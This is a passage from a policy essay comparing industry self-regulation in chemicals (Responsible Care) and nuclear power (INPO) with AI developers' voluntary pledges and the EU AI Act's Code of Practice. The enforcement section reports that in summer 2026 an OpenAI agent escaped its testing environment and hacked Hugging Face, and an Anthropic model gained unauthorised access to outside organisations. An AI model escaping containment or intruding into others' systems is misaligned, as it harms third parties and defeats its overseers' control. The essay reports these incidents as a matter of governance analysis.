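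At the end of the decade the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the association wanted to improve the industry's image and expected stricter regulation after Bhopal. Members promised to follow ten principles, such as reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public, and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The industry also presented the programme as a matter of culture. *Voluntary Codes*, which covers the Canadian version, quotes a description of it as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking".

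The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. About one in ten answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*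 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The group tried again in 1998, two years after the association introduced voluntary peer reviews, and only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

### What King and Lenox found

Scholars disagreed about whether a scheme like this could work. Many economists expected poor performers to join to improve their reputations and then do little. Others thought embarrassment in front of peers, new norms and shared know-how would improve even the laggards.

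King and Lenox tested these predictions using the toxic release reports that American manufacturers must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill at which a company must notify the authorities. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then had to allow for the fact that large plants release more than small ones and that some products are dirtier to make. For each year and each narrow sector, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit:

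expected emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers fitted to that sector's data for that year. A plant's score is the standardised difference between its actual and expected emissions. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the average fell from one year to the next.

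Firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After adjusting for size, starting emissions and other differences, the researchers found that members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996, by 0.045 points a year on the standardised scale. The gap is small but hard to attribute to chance.

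King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. They suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing outsiders' attention to them.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When the researchers used a method that removes fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. The main firm-level model explains less than 7% of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members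 were also lagging in an industry whose total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

Responsible Care may still have given its members what they wanted. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had noted that a trade association can protect its members "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself". This seriously weakens the argument that concern for reputation will keep companies responsible.

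### Accidents and auditors

Later research supports the finding on pollution but reports more favourable results on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, adjusting for firms' choice of whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method put the benefit at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so its size is uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme, which did not yet have any compulsory outside checks.

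Self-interest probably explains some of the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, voluntary codes work best where a company would bear much of the damage itself. The benefit may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found that membership no longer reduced accidents significantly, either because the programme had become less effective or because other companies had caught up with its members.

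In 2002 the association, renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced an overhaul of Responsible Care. Government rules by then covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues. Every member now had to hire independent auditors and complete a first audit between 2005 and the end of 2007.

The audits appear to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The 2014 draft of the accident study cites a 2013 version of the emissions research as evidence that members cut pollution more after certification, but the December 2013 draft of the emissions research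 had already reported no significant effect.

Results have been better for ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard on which the council modelled its audits. The two studies of it that Vidovic and colleagues judge most systematic both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones, so outside audits can help. But the Responsible Care auditor checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals and did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass without becoming cleaner than its competitors.

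### Inspections by other operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered serious damage to its fuel. Later that year the operators of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously, according to INPO's contribution to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

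INPO writes standards that often exceed the legal minimum and sends a team to each plant about every two years to evaluate it against them. A full review team has usually had 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other companies' plants. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and assess the plant's safety culture. The plant receives an overall score from 1 to 5, and the team presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. Between visits, INPO staff monitor data from every plant for signs of decline.

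The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, and plants' scores affect members' premiums. Because the policyholders own the insurer, a badly run plant is a financial risk to its competitors. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if claims for harm to the public from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors must also contribute.

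Chief executives also meet several times a year, and attendance is compulsory when they discuss plant evaluations. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the heads of poorly performing plants must explain their problems and planned solutions to the group. Jim von Suskil, a vice president at the operator NRG Energy, said they were "really challenged by their peers". If a company still does not respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership.

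### The regulator in the closet

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of INPO. The title describes the operators' position, since a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees considered INPO a striking success and attributed this partly to culture, devoting a chapter to what he called "industrial morality". But he did not think culture was the only cause. King and Lenox summarise the other factors he identified: few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

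An operator that ignores INPO may have to deal with the NRC. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Under its current policy, INPO tells a company about any violation the company must report, and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the company does not report it.

INPO's effect on safety is difficult to measure. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and that worker accident rates are near record lows, but this is its own account of its success. Every operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. INPO also keeps individual plants' reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, which makes it harder for outsiders to check its judgements. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. INPO's record is therefore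 good evidence that a safety culture can last for decades, but not that it can last without outside enforcement.

The next few years may provide a better test. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable where participants discussed recent developments that had challenged the NRC's independence. If operators stop fearing the commission, Rees's argument implies that INPO's ratings will carry less weight, while premise 2 implies that standards should hold.

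### What frontier developers have

Four features separate INPO from the early Responsible Care programme, and AI developers have only parts of them.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, peer pressure, suspension | Little from peers; some legal penalties |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with optional peer review from 1996 | Visit by an outside team about every two years | Mostly their own tests and outside testers they invite |
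| Shared liability | Reputation | Reputation, mutual insurance and accident claims | Reputation |
| Regulator in reserve | None enforcing the codes | NRC, which can close a plant | Some legal duties, but no American licensing body |

Developers coordinate on safety through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Schuett and colleagues count as a form of self-regulation. The forum has nothing comparable to INPO's inspections and ratings, though the White House accord of September 2026 promises auditors. The chemical industry's experience suggests it will matter greatly whether those auditors test how dangerous a model is or only confirm that the developer has a process for testing it.

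Of these features, AI developers most clearly have a shared reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that a catastrophe at one company would damage the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry. This gives developers a reason to care about one another's standards. Chemical companies had the same reason after Bhopal, but emissions from members of their self-regulation program still fell no faster than those of other companies.

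The small number of frontier developers should make an INPO-style scheme easier to run. INPO has only 22 members. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered the model for offshore drilling and noted, as one difference between the industries, that just 26 utilities owned all US reactors. Competition between AI developers is a bigger obstacle than their number. Many utilities had little to lose by helping one another, but AI developers are trying to win the same customers. INPO survived when parts of the electricity market opened to competition, but by then it had years of practice and a regulator's backing.

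AI companies could create much of this themselves by inspecting one another, scoring the results and setting up a mutual insurer, if antitrust law allowed it. But they could not give anyone the legal power to shut down a member that ignored its score. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, accepted a similar limit when he said any INPO for the oil industry would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

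## The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 and whether companies kept them

AI developers' main collective response to calls for regulation has been to make promises to governments, first at the White House in 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both sets of promises are public, and outsiders have compared them with what the companies later did. This comparison is a fairly direct test of premise 1, that companies already act responsibly.

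### The White House commitments

President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. On 21 July the administration announced that those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had agreed to voluntary commitments, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the announcement. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

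The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is only three pages long. In it the companies promise to:

1. test new models by trying to make them misbehave, which is called red-teaming, with help from outside experts;
2. share information about dangers with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff;
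4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models covered only future ones. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could have released a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

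In September 2023 the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" and said it would pursue legislation. Under the companies' own text, the pledges last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A year later Kwon cited OpenAI's federal commitments in his letter against SB 1047. This did not breach the pledges, which name no particular law and do not oblige the companies to support one. But the companies had described the pledges as a stopgap, so it is hard to use them to argue that a permanent rule is unnecessary.

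### Scoring sixteen companies

The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept their pledges. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford later checked all sixteen signatories much more thoroughly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

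The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording, since it is hard to say what a company must do to count as "protecting children".

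The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. This looks alarming because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The average for this commitment is 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has a zero in the text but full marks in the table of scores.

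A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. I would rely more on the red-teaming scores, because a company reveals little by confirming that it tests its models. Only seven of the sixteen had published evidence of internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they covered all the dangers listed in the pledge.

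The scoring was also generous in places. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies with no sound or image models got the points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average drops to 47%. Every company earned a point for reporting what its models can do, which it would presumably have done anyway to sell them. But the researchers were stricter than some companies were in judging themselves. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for offering rewards for reporting bugs without specifying that the rewards covered its AI systems.

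It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers did not score the companies' practices before July 2023, or compare the companies with others that never signed, as King and Lenox did for chemical firms. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the promises better before they signed. If so, OpenAI's score supports premise 1 for OpenAI, but not for the companies that scored 37%.

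### Seoul and the February deadline

Governments asked for more promises at a series of international summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for pre-release testing.

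On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the White House promises almost item by item and adds a promise that is much easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework by the following summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

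MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined just before the deadline, bringing the total to twenty. The following month METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, listed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Status in March 2025 | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework on METR's list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
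| Draft on METR's list | xAI | |
| Similar document, outside METR's twelve | IBM, Samsung | |
| No document listed | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework at or soon after the deadline, or nine without xAI's draft. The version of that draft on METR's list has a file date of 20 February, so xAI may have been late as well. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and judged on 19 February that ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) breaks the group's results down into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

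METR's December 2025 update lists the same twelve companies as before, so eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework that METR counted.

Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before the pledge, and the drafters in Seoul drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). So at most seven of the original sixteen wrote a framework because of the pledge. That is still a real effect, and the timing supports it. Hersey (2025) reported in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that companies had only just started to publish when the Paris summit opened.

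Companies that published nothing faced no penalty and little embarrassment. The French hosts of the Paris summit had shifted its focus to investment and innovation and left the Seoul promises off the programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on company frameworks in hotels around the city. The governments that had collected the promises barely asked about them when they fell due, which weakened the reputational pressure that is supposed to make companies keep voluntary promises.

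### What the companies published

Companies that published a framework met the deadline, but they had also made promises about its contents. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven. In March, the frameworks from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI had neither. By December, Nvidia and xAI had each added one, but Cohere still had neither. Cohere's head of research, Sara Hooker, told the Paris summit that the company had concentrated on privacy and security, while others had focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". That focus may be sensible for a company that sells to businesses, but Cohere had signed up to a framework about severe risks.

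The Seoul text also required thresholds clear enough for someone to tell whether a model had crossed them. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the frameworks low scores overall, gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Some companies judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any one company breaking its own rules. Lisa Soder of the policy research group Interface complained in Paris about phrases such as "we may decide", which do not commit a company to anything.

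These gaps make it difficult to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers because it "often remains unclear" whether companies do. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. To address the same problem, Wang and her colleagues wanted governments to define what counts as keeping a pledge when they negotiate it, and to require each company to report publicly on what it had done. They suggested a first report after six months.

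### What the pledges achieved

Defenders of the pledges can argue that a law would have taken far longer. The White House secured the first signatures less than three months after its first meeting with chief executives. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, took effect in January 2026, two and a half years after the first companies signed. In the meantime, researchers and campaigners could measure companies against their pledges. At Seoul, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted that the pledges would speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Both predictions were at least partly right. Most of the frameworks METR counted have the same main components, and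 Wang and her colleagues could score companies only because those companies had made public promises.

The claim that pledges reached companies beyond the law's reach is weaker. Seven of the twenty Seoul signatories came from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and of the seven, only G42 and Naver, a South Korean company, are on METR's list. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The Chinese companies were also already regulated. Since August 2023, China has required providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release, although its rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Signing in Seoul committed Zhipu to more than Chinese law did, but it seems to have had little effect that outsiders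 can see.

The defenders' best evidence is that lawmakers borrowed from the pledges. METR's December update sets passages from company frameworks beside SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Like the Seoul text, the law and the code both call for developers to define danger thresholds in advance and plan what to do if they are reached. Similar wording does not prove borrowing, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that company frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

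This gives some support to the "not yet" version of the appeal to responsible culture. Legislators who waited could copy provisions that companies had already tried, which probably made their laws better than what they would have written in 2023. But while they waited, nobody could make the eight missing signatories publish anything, or stop a company from weakening its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

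The fact that laws borrowed from the pledges does not support the stronger claim that pledges make law unnecessary, since the borrowing counts as a success only because laws followed. Several supporters said when the companies signed that the pledges were not a substitute for law. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in Seoul that the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

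## Codes of conduct and the EU AI Act

The European Union was already working on a binding law, the AI Act, when the White House collected its first pledges. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others nearly unregulated. General-purpose systems were hard to classify this way because one system can do thousands of tasks, only some of them high-risk. While the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, worked on the proposal, companies lobbied both over how to classify these systems.

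### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. The company argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system "by itself", though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It said it controlled those uses by barring harmful applications, giving extra scrutiny to fields such as law and medicine, monitoring customers for abuse, and releasing products with tight restrictions that it gradually loosened. OpenAI called this approach "industry-leading". It also cited its corporate structure, in which a non-profit's board had to put social benefit first.

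OpenAI did not oppose the Act and accepted that AI needed oversight "beyond industry alone", but it wanted an exemption from the high-risk duties. Under a Council draft from June 2022, the provider of a general-purpose system could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to think people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI pointed out that this condition rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

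The criticism was sound, and its validity did not depend on OpenAI having a safety programme. The proposed replacement comes closer to an appeal to responsible culture, because a company that behaved as OpenAI said it already did would have avoided the high-risk duties. Unlike a pledge, the replacement would have made good practice a legal condition, but OpenAI's wording did not specify who would check the assessments or decide which steps were reasonable.

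OpenAI also made a version of the lag claim in the paper. The draft Act required a new assessment whenever a provider substantially modified a high-risk system, and OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes, such as updates to keep up with new forms of hate speech. It suggested letting providers make safety changes immediately and roll them back if they proved harmful. The complaint is precise and has a workable remedy, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that, as a general-purpose provider, it might not face these assessments.

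Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, along with an account of an earlier meeting in Brussels. According to a Commission source, OpenAI's staff said that they knew the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. They did not say outright that the company deserved lighter rules as a result. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now took the white paper's message to be "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that companies boast about their safety work but refuse when someone proposes to make it "a regulatory floor". His complaint is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose exemption would have written some of its practices into law, though only as a way out of stricter duties.

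### "Mandatory self-regulation"

By June 2023 Parliament had settled on a separate category for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by other companies to many tasks. Their developers would have to show the authorities the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. A Stanford study found that the main developers mostly did not meet Parliament's requirements at the time. They rarely disclosed enough about their data and computing power, so companies could not honestly have claimed that they were already doing what Parliament wanted on disclosure.

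Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials had held on AI so far that year in its investigation *Byte by byte* (2023). Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told the group that staff from Microsoft's ethics team had urged her to prefer voluntary commitments to mandatory ones. Microsoft later asked governments to delete references to independent experts from the foundation-model rules. Meta sent governments a 134-page table modelled on the negotiators' own, with a column headed "Meta's suggestion" in place of the one for the agreed text.

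Two European start-ups probably had more influence on their own governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and lobbyist for Mistral, a French developer founded that spring. As minister he had called for "more regulation", but he now wrote that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the models, and the German government adopted the same position. Both companies relied less on their own good conduct than on the argument that Europe needed its own AI industry and that heavy rules would kill it. That argument lost some force in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership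 with Microsoft.

The governments' answer was nevertheless self-regulation. In November 2023 they circulated Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", which is an informal document that governments use to float a position. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The scheme would have worked like this:

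1. Each developer would have to publish a model card for every foundation model, including the results of tests for bias and security. Existing best practice among developers would determine the contents.
2. A governance body could write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report one another's breaches to it.
3. Nobody would face sanctions at first.
4. After an observation period, if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and not corrected the breaches, the EU could design a system of sanctions, following an analysis of what had gone wrong and an impact assessment.

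Although publishing a card would have been "mandatory", no authority could have penalised a developer for failing to do so. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", which would have placed stricter duties on the most powerful models.

The paper did name the evidence that would justify sanctions, which gave critics a way to challenge its "not yet". But the condition was weak, because the governments did not say how long the observation period would last and only breaches of transparency counted towards sanctions. A developer could have published an accurate model card for a dangerous model without triggering sanctions.

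Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, rejected the proposal within days. He told Briganti (2023), in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*, that it gave companies "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules" and that Parliament wanted clear obligations backed by sanctions. He also cited the instability in the governance of OpenAI, whose board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within a week. A year earlier, the company had offered European officials that same board as a reason for confidence. The problem with premise 2, that good practice will last, is that the people in charge of safety work can change as quickly as they did at OpenAI. The episode does not show that OpenAI's safety work was poor.

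### Legal duties with a code attached

On 27 November negotiators made no progress on foundation models, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported. They reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The deal gave Parliament binding duties and a stricter tier. It also included the code that the three governments wanted, but backed it with law.

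*The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, from the International Bar Association, notes that the Act divides general-purpose models into two categories, whereas the non-paper had proposed one. Every provider has to document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. A Code of Practice sets out the methods in three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

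Independent experts wrote the Code in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, including the companies it would cover (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in another way (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The White House and Seoul pledges were not backed by a comparable binding law.

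### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A September 2026 version of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

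OpenAI presented the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, and it later cited its signature when lobbying in California. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, Mistral signed even though it and other European companies had recently asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused. Companies may also have had practical reasons to sign, since Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

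Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kroet (2025) reported his saying that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Both objections are about the Code's text, and a lawyer could check them by comparing it with the Act. They are not appeals to responsible culture, since both would stand even if Meta did no safety work. If Kaplan was right about the Code's scope, refusing to sign was a reasonable way to accept the law without the additional measures. Meta was still bound by the Act, so we can infer little from its refusal about whether it would behave well without rules.

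### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

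Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Until then, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that there were more than thirty recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

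The office faced a harder case that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

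By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, even though both companies had signed the whole Code. Researchers scoring the White House pledges could only record a zero when they found no public evidence of a practice, whereas the AI Office can request the evidence and fine a company that withholds it. However, the only known enforcement so far is requests for information, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

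### Whether the Code answers the lag claim

The Act's history supports the claim that law lags behind technology. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and within two years legislators had to add a new category of model while companies and governments fought over it. If the 2021 proposal had included detailed test methods, they would now be badly out of date.

The final design deals with most of this problem. The Act states the duty, for example to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Code describes current methods. The AI Office can update the Code without reopening the Act. A company that invents a better method before the next update can use it instead, if it shows that the method meets the duty. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar approach, starting with broad duties and adding detail as regulators learn. An executive who objects only that fixed rules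 go out of date should find this arrangement acceptable, and most of the large Western developers signed the Code.

The Code's flexibility does not solve two other kinds of delay. The first is the time between agreeing on a law and enforcing it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers more than two and a half years after the December 2023 deal, and in that time AI agents went from a novelty to something that could break into another company's systems. A flexible text does not help while nobody can enforce it. The second comes from the Act's scope, because the Code can change how a company meets a duty but cannot create a duty that the Act lacks. If the experts who doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents are right, legislators would have to amend the Act, and the lag claim is that they do this too slowly. But a voluntary code alone would have left the same gap and created no duties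 at all, so this is a reason to draft the law's scope broadly, not to do without a law.

### What the companies changed

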